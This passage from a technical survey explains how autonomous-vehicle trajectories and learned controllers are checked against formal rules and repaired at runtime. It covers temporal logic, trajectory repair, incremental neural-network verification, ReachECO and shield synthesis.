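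Lin and colleagues also use operators that look backwards. O φ ("once") means that φ holds now or held at some earlier time, and H[0,3] φ ("historically") means that φ has held throughout the last three seconds. Their stop-line rule is:

G((passing the line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) → O H[0,3](line in front ∧ standing still))

A car that passes the line at a stop sign must therefore have stood in front of it for three seconds.

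STL also has a numerical reading, called robustness, which measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula. A positive value means that it satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. The rules for computing it are short:

- The robustness of "distance > 0" is the distance itself.
- The robustness of ¬φ is minus that of φ.
- For φ ∧ ψ it is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
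- For G[a,b] φ it is the smallest value of φ in the interval, and for F[a,b] φ the largest.

If the speed limit is 90 km/h and a car reaches at most 85 km/h, the robustness of G(speed < 90) is 5.

### The last moment to obey

Robustness measures how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, but a repair also needs to know when. Lin and colleagues define the time-to-violation, TV, step by step along the formula:

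- TV of a basic statement p at step k is k if p is false there, and ∞ otherwise.
- TV of φ ∨ ψ is the larger of the two values, because the violation begins only when both have failed. For φ ∧ ψ it is the smaller.
- TV of G[a,b] φ at step k is the smallest TV of φ at any step from k + a to k + b. For F[a,b] φ it is the largest.

The time-to-comply, TC, is the latest step at which the car can still leave the planned trajectory and obey the rule:

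TC = max{k ≤ TV : the original inputs before step k, followed by some allowed inputs from step k on, satisfy the rule}

If no such step exists, TC is −∞.

Suppose a car drives at a steady 8 m/s towards a stop line 23.5 m ahead, and its planned trajectory crosses the line without stopping. The car can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 8²/(2 × 8) = 4 m to stop. The trajectory has 20 time steps of 0.2 seconds each.

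| Step | Time | Distance to the line | Can the car still stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.2 s | 5.9 m | yes |
| 12 | 2.4 s | 4.3 m | yes |
| 13 | 2.6 s | 2.7 m | no |
| 14 | 2.8 s | 1.1 m | no |
| 15 | 3.0 s | −0.5 m | the car has crossed the line |

Here TV is 15 and TC is 12, as in one of Lin and colleagues' test cases. By step 20 the planned trajectory is 8.5 m past the line, so the robustness of "the line stays in front" is −8.5 m. If the car brakes fully from step 12, it stops 0.3 m before the line, so the robustness becomes 0.3 m.

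Branching off at TC preserves the largest part of the original trajectory. It also leaves 2.4 seconds for new information to arrive before the car changes its behaviour. But the margin is small, and the car depends on its brakes working as the model predicts.

### From a broken rule to a new trajectory

The repair program sits between the planner and the controller and treats the planner as a black box. A monitor evaluates every new trajectory. If TV is ∞, the trajectory goes to the controller unchanged. Otherwise, the program has to choose how to satisfy the broken rule.

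Lin and colleagues prepare for this choice in advance by splitting each rule into simpler statements. For the stop-line rule, it is enough if one of these holds at every step of the trajectory:

- σ₁: the line was not in front of the car one step earlier.
- σ₂: the line is in front of the car.
- σ₃: no stop sign applies.
- σ₄: a traffic light controls the junction.
- σ₅: the car has already stood at the line for three seconds.

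A satisfiability solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true, proposes a statement to satisfy, starting with the one that seems easiest to change. Ordinary robustness is a poor measure of this because it would compare metres with metres per second. Lin and colleagues therefore sample 1,500 possible futures for the car and measure how often each statement holds in them. If a statement is currently false, its value is minus the share of futures in which it stays false. They sample offline and train a statistical model on the results to estimate the values while the car is driving.

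In the stop-line test, σ₁ had a value of −0.001, so the solver tried it first. But σ₁ is about the past, which no manoeuvre can change. The solver ruled out σ₁ and proposed σ₂, which the car can satisfy by braking.

The program then computes TC for that proposal. Examining every possible movement would take too long, so it tries a few extreme manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering. *Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repairing using Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Lin and Althoff, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, uses binary search to find the latest starting step. In the example above, the search would test full braking from steps 7, 11, 13 and 12. An untested manoeuvre might work from a later step, so the program may branch off earlier than necessary.

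The program computes a reachable set, which contains the positions and speeds the car can reach from TC onwards while satisfying the chosen statements and avoiding collisions. Computing this set exactly would be too slow, so the program uses a somewhat larger one. If even the larger set is empty, the proposal cannot work and the solver makes another. Otherwise, an optimiser looks inside the set for a comfortable trajectory, with low acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

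Because the set is too large, the optimiser can return a trajectory that slightly breaks the rule, so the monitor checks the trajectory and the program discards it if the check fails. Checking a 20-step trajectory is already as quick as checking a short delivery plan, so the method's time saving comes from finding the repair faster. The search considers only collisions and the broken rules, but braking hard to obey one rule could break another that the original trajectory obeyed, so the final check has to cover all the rules.

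Splitting the rule also excludes some lawful trajectories. A car that waits for three seconds and then crosses the line satisfies the original rule, but none of the five statements holds throughout its trajectory. σ₂ fails once the car crosses, and σ₅ is false until it has waited. The program instead plans a stop and repeats this repair in later planning cycles. Once the car has stood for three seconds, σ₅ is true and the monitor accepts the planner's trajectory. The monitor must keep a record of the wait from one cycle to the next, or the car would never be allowed to leave.

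### Repair compared with replanning

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 randomly selected scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways and junctions. They used formal versions of German traffic rules, and in each scenario a recorded vehicle broke a rule within four seconds. They compared repair with two programs that plan a new trajectory from scratch: one encodes the rules as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, and the other generates many candidate trajectories and tests the best-scoring first. The computing times below are for one scenario of each type, and the success rates are for the whole set.

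| | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV / TC in the example | 2.6 s / 2.4 s | 3.0 s / 2.4 s | 1.8 s / 1.0 s |
| Time: repair | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Time: mixed-integer replanning | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |
| Time: sampling-based replanning | 1,408 ms | 218 ms | 1,812 ms |
| Success: repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Success: mixed-integer replanning | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
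| Success: sampling-based replanning | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

Repair took 114 ms on average across all scenarios, and more than 96% of repairs took less than 200 ms. Repair tended to get faster as a collision came closer, because fewer reachable states were left to search, while the sampling-based planner got slower. In the priority example, the planner's usual 270 candidates included no lawful trajectory, and it needed 5,508 to find one.

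The mixed-integer planner often failed because it had to replace the area where two lanes cross with a larger polygon, which left the car no room, so much of this advantage does not come from keeping part of the old trajectory. A better test of reuse is to run the repair method from the car's current state, keeping none of the old trajectory. The average time then rose from 120 to 179 ms for the motorway rules and from 91 to 115 ms for the stop line, but fell from 181 to 117 ms for the priority rule, where finding TC took longer than it saved. Reuse therefore made the method at most about 1.5 times faster, and sometimes slower. It also made the ride smoother, measured by total jerk, for the motorway and stop-line rules but not for the priority rule.

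The method found no repair for a quarter of the priority violations. In some of these scenarios no lawful trajectory existed, but in others the simplifications may have kept the method from finding one, so a failed repair does not prove that the car has to break the rule.

Lin and colleagues also ran the method continuously in the driving simulator CARLA. The planner accounted for speed limits and traffic lights but not stop lines, so it kept producing trajectories that did not stop. The repair program corrected these trajectories in successive planning cycles until the car had waited three seconds. In another test, it made the car yield to oncoming traffic before turning left.

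They then installed the program in a Volkswagen van, which stopped at a real stop line for about five seconds instead of three, because processing the sensor data slowed the whole system. The delay was harmless at a stop line, but at a junction a late repair could miss TC. The road test also didn't cover the hardest part of the problem, because the stop-line rule doesn't depend on what other road users do.

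### When a prediction turns out to be wrong

A repaired trajectory that passes the monitor's check obeys the formal rules, provided that the car follows it and other road users move as predicted. In the CARLA tests, the program predicted that other vehicles would keep their current acceleration. If another driver brakes suddenly, a trajectory that passed the check can still break a rule.

Wang, Lin and Althoff (2024) show this happening in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Repair in Compliance with Formalized Traffic Rules*. Their program predicts how other drivers will react to the repair. Each driver has a courtesy factor between 0 and 1, the weight the driver gives to the automated car's interests over their own. In one simulation, the car was too close to a slow vehicle and could either brake or move into the left lane in front of another car. A program that ignored reactions selected braking.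 With a courtesy factor of 0.5, their program predicted that the driver in the left lane would slow down, so the lane change passed the check.

The driver's actual courtesy factor was 0.3. After 1.7 seconds, the program had lowered its estimate to 0.33, and the same lane change now broke the safe-distance rule. Only the program's model of the driver had changed since the first check, not the plan or the rule, but that change would have made a certificate for the first repair out of date in under two seconds. The program repaired the trajectory again by braking and steering back.

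In simulations with random starting conditions, predicting other drivers' reactions raised the share of successful repairs from 91.6% to 97.2%. But some of these repairs work by making another driver brake. When the other driver gave way in the lane-change example, the value of that driver's cost function, which combines comfort, speed and progress, rose by 45.5%. The formal rules allow this, but someone who approved a cautious planner might object to it.

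Programs can also allow for errors in their predictions. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts three seconds ahead and gradually enlarges the space each surrounding vehicle might occupy, up to twice its size. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates probabilities. At a busy junction, a car passed an ordinary check because it stayed within its permitted 0.3 m of sideways error. But the monitor calculated a 6% chance of a collision within ten seconds, based on the pedestrians' possible paths, and slowed the car down.

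If no repair works, Lin and colleagues propose switching to a fail-safe trajectory, which keeps the car safe indefinitely. Wang, Lin and Althoff compute one at the start of each planning cycle, so it is ready before the car needs it.

The guarantee also depends on the monitor being correct. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) mentions rule checkers whose program logic has been formally verified, but reports that simpler monitors are standard in practice.

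### Moving one waypoint

Trajectory repair is a form of runtime enforcement, which changes a system's behaviour during execution so that it obeys a specification. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster form of repair that usually changes one value at one point of the trajectory. The method acts when the robustness falls below a threshold θ, which can be above zero so that the car reacts before a violation.

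In an example from the REDriver paper, a car will be 8.15 m from the stop line after six seconds and 0.75 m past it after eight, when the light is red. The rule applies within 2 m of the line, so the robustness up to the six-second point is 8.15 − 2 = 6.15. This is the first point where the robustness is below the threshold, θ = 10. REDriver then computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each variable would raise the robustness. The gradient is 0.5 for the distance to the line and almost zero for the speed, so REDriver moves the six-second point back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 m.

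The robustness up to that point rises to 13.85, but the eight-second point is still past the line, so the trajectory still breaks the rule. To follow it, the car would also have to cover 16.6 m in two seconds, although its planned speeds are only about 4 to 5 m/s. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that REDriver ignores connections between variables, such as position and speed, because it has no access to the planner's internal model. The edit brings the trajectory closer to following the rule, and REDriver can make another edit when the planner produces its next trajectory. Lin and colleagues' program would reject the edited trajectory in its final check.

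The evidence for REDriver is therefore experimental. Sun and colleagues tested it in a simulator with Apollo, an open-source driving system, at three junctions where Apollo often broke Chinese traffic-light rules. They ran each setting 100 times.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, best θ | REDriver, θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 passes | 99 passes | 80 passes |
| Single-direction | 18 passes | 96 passes | 35 passes |
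| T-junction | 45 passes | 55 passes | 43 passes |

At the first two junctions, most of Apollo's failures came from hesitating at a green light, and REDriver made it drive on. At the T-junction, Apollo's own emergency stop often overrode REDriver's edits. With a threshold of 1.0, REDriver edited up to half of all trajectories, including many that were fine. Each check took about 2 ms on average.

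The formal rules are also one interpretation of the law, and a court might interpret it differently. For example, Sun and colleagues' version of the red-light rule requires a car within 2 m of the line to slow to below 0.5 m/s within three seconds. They explain that such numbers make vague legal wording precise enough to check.

### Blocking a trajectory is not enough

A monitor can also simply reject unlawful trajectories. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a system that checks every trajectory from a learned planner against fixed criteria for collisions, road boundaries and progress. If the checker rejects them all, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle. The checker tests that manoeuvre too, and the model uses any problems the checker finds to revise its proposal. The table shows the effect of adding each part, measured in a simulator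 with unusual road situations.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With trajectory checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect perception | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checks alone prevented most collisions, but the car completed fewer routes because its only option was a cautious fallback. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but caused some new collisions. Even with perfect perception, the checks didn't prevent every collision. The vision-language model also takes seconds to respond, which would be too slow for a car 2.4 seconds from its last chance to brake.

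Sometimes no trajectory obeys every rule, for instance when a stalled lorry blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid line. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) points out that planners that treat all rules as strict constraints find no solution in such cases and may freeze, which can itself be dangerous. Its method computes a range of compromises, each of which could improve on one rule only by doing worse on another. The choice between them depends on which rule matters more, so someone with authority over the rules has to set those priorities in advance.

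## Learned controllers: reusing a proof after the network is changed

Trajectory repair leaves the planner unchanged, so a planner that ignores stop lines needs the same correction in every cycle. If the planner or controller is a neural network, engineers can retrain it instead. They may also round its weights so that it runs on a cheaper chip, or change it for other reasons unrelated to safety. Either way, the proof for the old network doesn't automatically cover the new one.

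### Why a weight change has no boundary

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and adds up the results. In many networks it then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tiny network steers a robot back to the middle of a corridor. The input x is the robot's sideways offset, from −1 m to 1 m, and the output is the speed at which it returns:

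speed = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The speed must never exceed 1.2 m/s. If an engineer raises the weight of the first term from 1 to 1.1, the speed changes at every position to the right of the centre. In a larger network, each input activates many neurons, and an update usually changes weights in several layers, so few inputs keep exactly the same output.

When a hospital robot takes corridor B instead of corridor A, the other steps of its plan stay the same. Updating a neural network leaves no such unchanged part, so keeping only the results whose dependencies are unchanged would save almost nothing. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an update can slightly change every constraint in the verification problem. The usual techniques for reusing a solver's results are designed for cases where a few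 constraints are added or removed and the rest stay the same. The old proof may still be useful, because a slightly different network may have a similar proof.

### Single outputs and whole executions

Most research on re-checking changed networks concerns properties of a single output, which must lie in a permitted set for every input in some region. The corridor robot's speed limit is an example. Researchers often test their methods on image classifiers, which should give the same label when the pixels change slightly, and on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

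These properties aren't temporal, although the literature calls them safety properties, because they don't cover the order of events or what an output leads to. A temporal property concerns the controller and its surroundings together, for example that the robot reaches the ward without touching a wall. A sequence of speed commands can drive the robot into a wall even if every command is within its limit.

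### IVAN: starting from the old cases

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool for re-checking properties of single outputs. IVAN builds on branch and bound, the dominant method for verifying networks exactly, which starts by computing a rough bound on the output for the whole input region. If the verifier bounds the two terms of the corridor network separately, each can be as high as 1, so the speed might reach 2 m/s and the check is inconclusive.

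The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0, and if x is negative, the first term is 0. The speed is at most 1 in both cases. The proof is a tree, with the undecided problem at the root and the two settled cases as leaves. Larger networks may need hundreds of splits, and the verifier uses a heuristic to choose which neuron to split on.

After an update, IVAN starts from the leaves of the old tree. If the new weights are 1.1 and 1.05, the speed is at most 1.1 in one case and 1.05 in the other, so the proof takes two calculations instead of three. If a leaf no longer passes, IVAN splits it further. IVAN reuses only the old proof's division into cases. Because the leaves cover every input and IVAN recalculates each one for the new network, the method is sound for any changes to the weights that keep the arrangement of neurons the same.

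Some of the old splits may have done little to improve the bound. IVAN scores each split by the smaller of the improvements in its two branches. When it removes a poor split, it keeps the branch whose bound was closer to the bound before the split. It also adjusts the heuristic to favour splits that worked well. In Ugare and colleagues' example, checking the modified network took nine bound calculations from scratch, five starting from the old leaves, and three starting from the pruned tree.

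When only the last layer changes, the old leaves are guaranteed to be enough for a proof if the update is small enough. For a limit on one output, the largest change the theorem allows is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, divided by the greatest length of the vector that enters the last layer. In the corridor network this is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2. The two weights changed by 0.1 and 0.05, a combined change of √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11. This is less than 0.2, so the old leaves are still enough.

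### Speed-ups by type of change

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers and on ACAS Xu. The table shows IVAN's speedup over checking the modified network from scratch. A value below 1 means that IVAN was slower.

| Change to the weights | Image classifiers | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16-bit integers | 1.87–4.43× | 9.5× |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 1.25–2.02× | 3.1× |
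| Random changes of 2% to every weight | 1.29–1.97× | – |
| Random changes of 5% to every weight | 0.57–1.57× | – |
| Random changes of 10% to every weight | 0.57–1.05× | – |

The savings were largest for properties that were hard to prove. In the best case, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy properties took slightly longer than before because IVAN has to store the tree. After large random changes to the network, the old splits no longer suited it and misdirected the search.

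Yang and colleagues' solver, DeepInc, also revisits the leaves of the old search. If the old network violated the property, DeepInc first looks for a new counterexample in the same case. On ACAS Xu networks with weight changes of up to 5%, it was faster than an ordinary solver in 81% of the tests and halved the total time. In the slower tests that ended in a counterexample, the new counterexample was in a different case from the old one. The advantage at 5% may not hold for the image classifiers, which have up to 9,508 neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

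### Keeping bounds and conflicts

A verifier can also store a set for each layer that contains every combination of values the layer can produce. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse these sets after an update. The old proof still holds if each changed layer maps the stored set before it into the stored set after it, and the last layer's outputs are still permitted. These checks can run in parallel. If a layer produces values outside its stored set, the verifier can enlarge that set and check whether a later layer brings the values back within the old bounds. In the worst case, the first layer fails and the verifier has to start again.

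Cheng and Yan tested this on a model car whose network picks the next point to drive towards. After fine-tuning, re-checks took between 4% and 38% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. They verified only the layers after the image-processing part, because verification tools couldn't handle the whole network.

A third kind of reuse is sound only if the network stays the same. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that cannot occur together with a violation. In the corridor network, an active first neuron is a conflict because the speed cannot exceed 1.2 m/s while it is active. This remains true if the next check covers only offsets up to 0.5 m. But if an engineer raises the first weight to 1.3, the speed reaches 1.3 m/s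 at the right-hand wall, and a verifier that kept the conflict would skip the case that contains the violation. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore reuse conflicts only when the new check is on the same network and adds no inputs or forbidden outputs.

Under these conditions, reuse made it 1.35 times faster to find how much an image can change before its label might change. In another test, it made checks for a spacecraft docking controller 1.92 times faster. Those checks help prove a temporal property, that the spacecraft reaches the dock and avoids unsafe states. A second network assigns a number to each state, and the property holds if the numbers meet certain conditions at each step, much as Livingston's annotations prove that a robot reaches its goals. When a condition fails, the engineers retrain the second network, which changes its weights, so conflicts can carry over only between parts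 of the same check, not after retraining.

### Controllers that allow local repairs

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that checks whole executions directly and repairs the controller when the check fails. To avoid the problem of unbounded changes, ReachECO uses a controller that divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and always takes the same action within a cell. Engineers can train this controller much like an ordinary neural network, but it is equivalent to a digital circuit. A repair corrects the controller's output in selected cells and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, rather like a shield built into the controller.

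The new action can still affect what happens later, because it takes the system to different states. As at the stop line, the repair may also have to start well before the violation. In one benchmark, a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can reduce the closing speed by up to 100 m/s², about ten times what an ordinary car's brakes can do. Suppose that the cars are 2.5 m apart and the controller doesn't brake:

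| Time | Without braking | With full braking from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 m apart, closing at 20 m/s | 2.5 m apart, closing at 20 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.5 m apart, closing at 20 m/s | 1.0 m apart, closing at 10 m/s |
| 0.2 s | collision at 0.125 s | 0.5 m apart, closing at 0 m/s |

At 0.1 seconds, the car on the left hasn't crashed, but it needs 20² / (2 × 100) = 2 m to stop closing the gap and has only 0.5 m. Kresse and colleagues call a state like this "losing" because no action can prevent the crash.

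### From failed boxes to a repaired controller

There are infinitely many states, so ReachECO works with boxes, which give a range for each variable, such as a distance of 2 to 3 m and a closing speed of 19 to 20 m/s. It starts with boxes that cover all the initial states and proceeds as follows:

1. For each box, it computes boxes that contain every state the system can reach by the next control step, and every state it can pass through on the way. It cuts the new boxes at the cell borders, so that the controller takes a single action in each.
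2. A box fails if the system might touch an unsafe state on the way or end up in a state already known to be losing.
3. For each failed box, ReachECO looks for another action that keeps the system safe for one step. If it finds none, it goes back to the preceding box and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, and so on.
4. It turns the safe continuations it finds into a constraint on the actions in the cells they pass through.
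5. A solver chooses one action for each cell so that all the constraints hold, including those from earlier repairs. It prefers actions close to the original ones.

When two failed boxes lie in the same cell but need different actions, ReachECO goes back further and tries to separate them at an earlier step. If it reaches the initial states without a solution, it returns "unknown". A safe controller may still exist, because the boxes also contain some states the system can't reach, and the search may not have tried every action.

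After a repair, ReachECO recomputes all the boxes from the earliest step that the new actions or newly discovered losing states could affect, and keeps the results for the steps before it. The repair may cause new failures later on, which ReachECO handles in the same way.

### A guarantee without a time limit

ReachECO returns a number of steps H along with the repaired controller. Kresse and colleagues prove that no execution from the initial states enters an unsafe state during the first H steps. H is infinite if, at some step, all the new boxes lie inside the boxes of the step before. From any state in those earlier boxes, the next step leads back into them, and ReachECO has already checked every movement on the way. The same holds for every later step, so a finite check covers infinite executions.

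The proof relies on three assumptions about the verifier:

- The boxes leave out no state that the system can reach, including states between two control steps.
- The verifier reports every box that fails.
- After a repair, it goes back far enough to recompute every step the repair could affect.

The equations of motion also have to be right, including the constant speed of the car in front.

If the task has a goal, the theorem treats an execution as finished once it reaches the goal. It therefore guarantees only the weak until, ¬unsafe W goal, which holds even if a spacecraft hovers safely in front of the dock forever. In the docking benchmark, however, all the boxes had entered the goal region after a little over 850 steps, which proves the stronger property ¬unsafe U goal.

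### Results on three benchmarks

In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches. No entry in a 2025 verification competition certified a controller for the full set of starting states, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger set than the competition's. In the third benchmark, a car has to steer past two obstacles.

| | Following a car | Docking | Avoiding obstacles |
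|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers certified | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Unsafe simulated runs before repair | 12–33% | 0%, 0% and 24% | 0% |
| Time for checking and repair | 19 s on average | 15, 23 and 65 min | 42 s |
| Where the action changed | 12.6% of states on average | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 39 cells |

The 3,309 cells were less than 0.001% of that controller's cells. None of the five guarantees for the car-following task has a time limit.

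The method's main drawback is its long search times. When the cars started up to 30 m apart, a version of ReachECO that recorded no losing states took 163 seconds on average. Recording them during the search reduced the average to 29 seconds, and supplying the exact set of losing states in advance reduced it to 3 seconds. The results in the table cover distances up to 100 m, where trying eleven actions at each step was no longer feasible, so the search considered only full braking. All three benchmarks have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

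In a comparison on the car-following task, ReachECO and retraining both received the exact set of losing states. ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed the action in 8.2% of states. Retraining the same controllers on the failed cases took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of states, even though the training data included 100,000 safe examples with their original actions. The retrained controllers also passed the check, but someone who had approved the old behaviour would have had to review almost all of it again. With ordinary ReLU networks, retraining took 1,760 seconds on average and changed the action in 48% of states. A method that attaches local patches to such a network changed the action in only 1.2% of states, but the verifier couldn't process the patched network, so there was no proof that it was safe.

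Before the repair, the obstacle controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but it failed the check at the third step. Some of the 39 changed cells lie in places that the simulated car almost never visited. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the boxes may have contained dangerous states that the car could never reach. The repaired controller passes in either case, so a reviewer can't tell from the check whether the original needed repair.

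## Shields: enforcing the rules so that the repaired part need not be verified

ReachECO has to check a learned controller again after every change. A shield avoids this by checking each action just before the robot carries it out, and correcting or ruling out any that would break the specification. If a shield keeps a contaminated robot out of the ward, engineers can retrain or patch the controller without proving again that it obeys the hygiene rule. How much work this saves depends on which rules the shield can enforce and what it relies on.

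### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and halting it before a violation. One example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor runs an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor halts a program that tries to send one.

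Such a monitor observes only what has happened so far. It can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program may end first. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. For example, it can enforce a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver the service. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing at all still complies with this rule. The monitor can't enforce the requirement that every customer who pays is eventually served, because that is a liveness property.

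The monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose the hospital robot may block a lift door for at most 30 seconds. The monitor can stop the robot, but time keeps passing, so a robot stopped in the doorway will break the rule.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) study monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They require a monitor to be sound (its output always obeys the rule) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of executions that already obey the rule). If the monitor must output each valid action before it considers the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can still enforce only safety properties.

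A monitor that may delay actions can enforce more properties. In one example, customers take apples and pay for them, and the monitor holds back the first half of each purchase until the second arrives, then releases both together. Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce any property of finite executions by holding back actions until the whole sequence is valid. A robot can't use this method because it often has to move before anyone can tell what it will do next.

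### A shield for a traffic light

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, developed shields for systems that have to produce an output at every step, so the shield can neither halt the system nor delay it. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the junction of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, which can make it too complex to verify. The shield has to enforce only three rules:

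- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The green light can't pass from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and determines what the lights show. It has to be correct, meaning that the lights follow the rules whatever the controller outputs. It also has to interfere as little as possible. A shield that kept both lights red forever would be correct, but no one could cross the junction.

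Bloem and colleagues put two bugs into a controller and attached a shield. The table shows four steps from the test, listing the highway's light first.

| Step | Emergency vehicle | Controller's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | red, green | red, green |
| 7 | no | green, red | **red, red** |
| 8 | no | green, red | green, red |
| 12 | yes | red, green | **red, red** |

At step 7, the controller skipped the phase in which both lights are red. The shield turned both lights red, so the controller's next output was legal. If the shield had kept the farm road green instead, it would have had to correct step 8 too.

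After a correction, the shield also needs a rule for evaluating the controller's later outputs. Two outputs would have been legal at step 7, and the shield tracks both possibilities. It counts a later output as a new violation only if that output is illegal in both cases.

### Computing the shield as a game

Bloem and colleagues compute the shield by solving a safety game, in which one player has to avoid certain states forever. The first step is to find the states from which this is possible:

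νX. (Safe ∧ Pre(X))

As in the patching of robot controllers, Pre(X) contains the states from which the player can force the next state into X. The solver starts with X as the set of all safe states and repeatedly removes any state that is not in Pre(X), meaning that some input leaves no output that leads to a state in X. The states left at the end form the winning region. A state can be safe and still lie outside this region, as when a car hasn't crashed but can no longer stop in time. The shield therefore has to act when the controller is about to leave the winning region, which may be well before the controller breaks a rule.

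The method then builds a larger game that also records whether the shield has changed an output. After a violation, the shield has a recovery period of at most k consecutive steps in which it may change outputs. It loses if the final outputs break a rule or if it changes an output outside this period. The program tries k = 1 first and increases k if no winning strategy exists. If the controller commits another violation during the recovery period, the shield continues to enforce the rules but no longer limits its interference.

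For some rules no value of k is enough. Suppose a robot has to use the same lift all day, and the controller's first output illegally names both lifts. The shield chooses lift 1, but the controller chooses lift 2 from then on, so the shield has to correct every later output because of a single violation. A shield without a limit on interference could still enforce the rule.

A correction can also leave the controller with a wrong record of what has happened. In another test, a faulty arbiter tried to start a data transfer before the previous one had finished. The shield blocked the new transfer, but the arbiter acted as if the transfer had started and waited for it to end. The rule held, but the arbiter lost several steps before it could start another transfer.

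### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards, so its controller keeps changing. A proof about one version would soon be out of date. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) credit Alshiekh and colleagues with bringing shields to deep reinforcement learning in 2018.

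A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Given a list, the agent picks the action it expects to bring the most reward. For replacements, Georgescu and colleagues let the shield pick at random or follow the agent's own ranking of the actions. Both kinds of shield can give the same safety guarantee, but a random replacement may earn the agent less reward.

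The main example is a mine pump. A synthesised controller switches the pump on only when the water is high. A shield built from the same specification also lets the agent pump earlier, for instance while electricity is cheap. The agent can learn when pumping early saves money, even though the specification doesn't include prices.

### Why a repaired controller needs no new safety check

Bloem and colleagues call a shield S generic if the following holds for a specification φ:

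for every controller C, the combination of C and S satisfies φ

In the safety game, the controller's output is one of the opponent's moves, so a winning shield enforces the rules whatever the controller outputs. The existing proof therefore covers the original controller C, the repaired version C′ and any version that engineers write later. Engineers don't need to work out what an edit could affect, so the argument also works for neural networks, where one changed weight can affect almost every output. Bloem and colleagues suggest that developers could certify the shield, or the program that synthesises it, instead of the controller.

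The argument fails if the shield relies on properties of the old controller. Bloem and colleagues' method lets engineers list properties the controller is known to satisfy, which can make the shield simpler. But if a repair breaks one of these properties, the shield may do anything from then on. Their experiments didn't use this option, but engineers who do must re-check the listed properties after every repair.

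Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar dependence. Suppose a rule requires a program to close all its files before it exits, and another tool has inserted a closing command at every exit. The monitor can then safely let the program open files. If a programmer later deletes one of these commands, the monitor may let the program exit with a file still open.

The model also has to be correct, and a repair can expose an error in it. For example, the old controller may always have used a working cleaning station, while the new one uses a second station that has run out of disinfectant but still has its old label. The shield then lets a contaminated robot into the ward. The proof covers both controllers within the model, but the hospital has practical experience only with the old one.

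The shield's sensors have to be reliable too. If the sensor at the isolation room fails to detect the robot, the shield's record stays *clean*. The shield also has to control every way of performing a forbidden action. Schneider notes that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including those hidden deep in the system. If a repair gives the hospital robot a new skill, such as asking a porter to push it, the robot may be able to enter the ward without any command passing through the shield.

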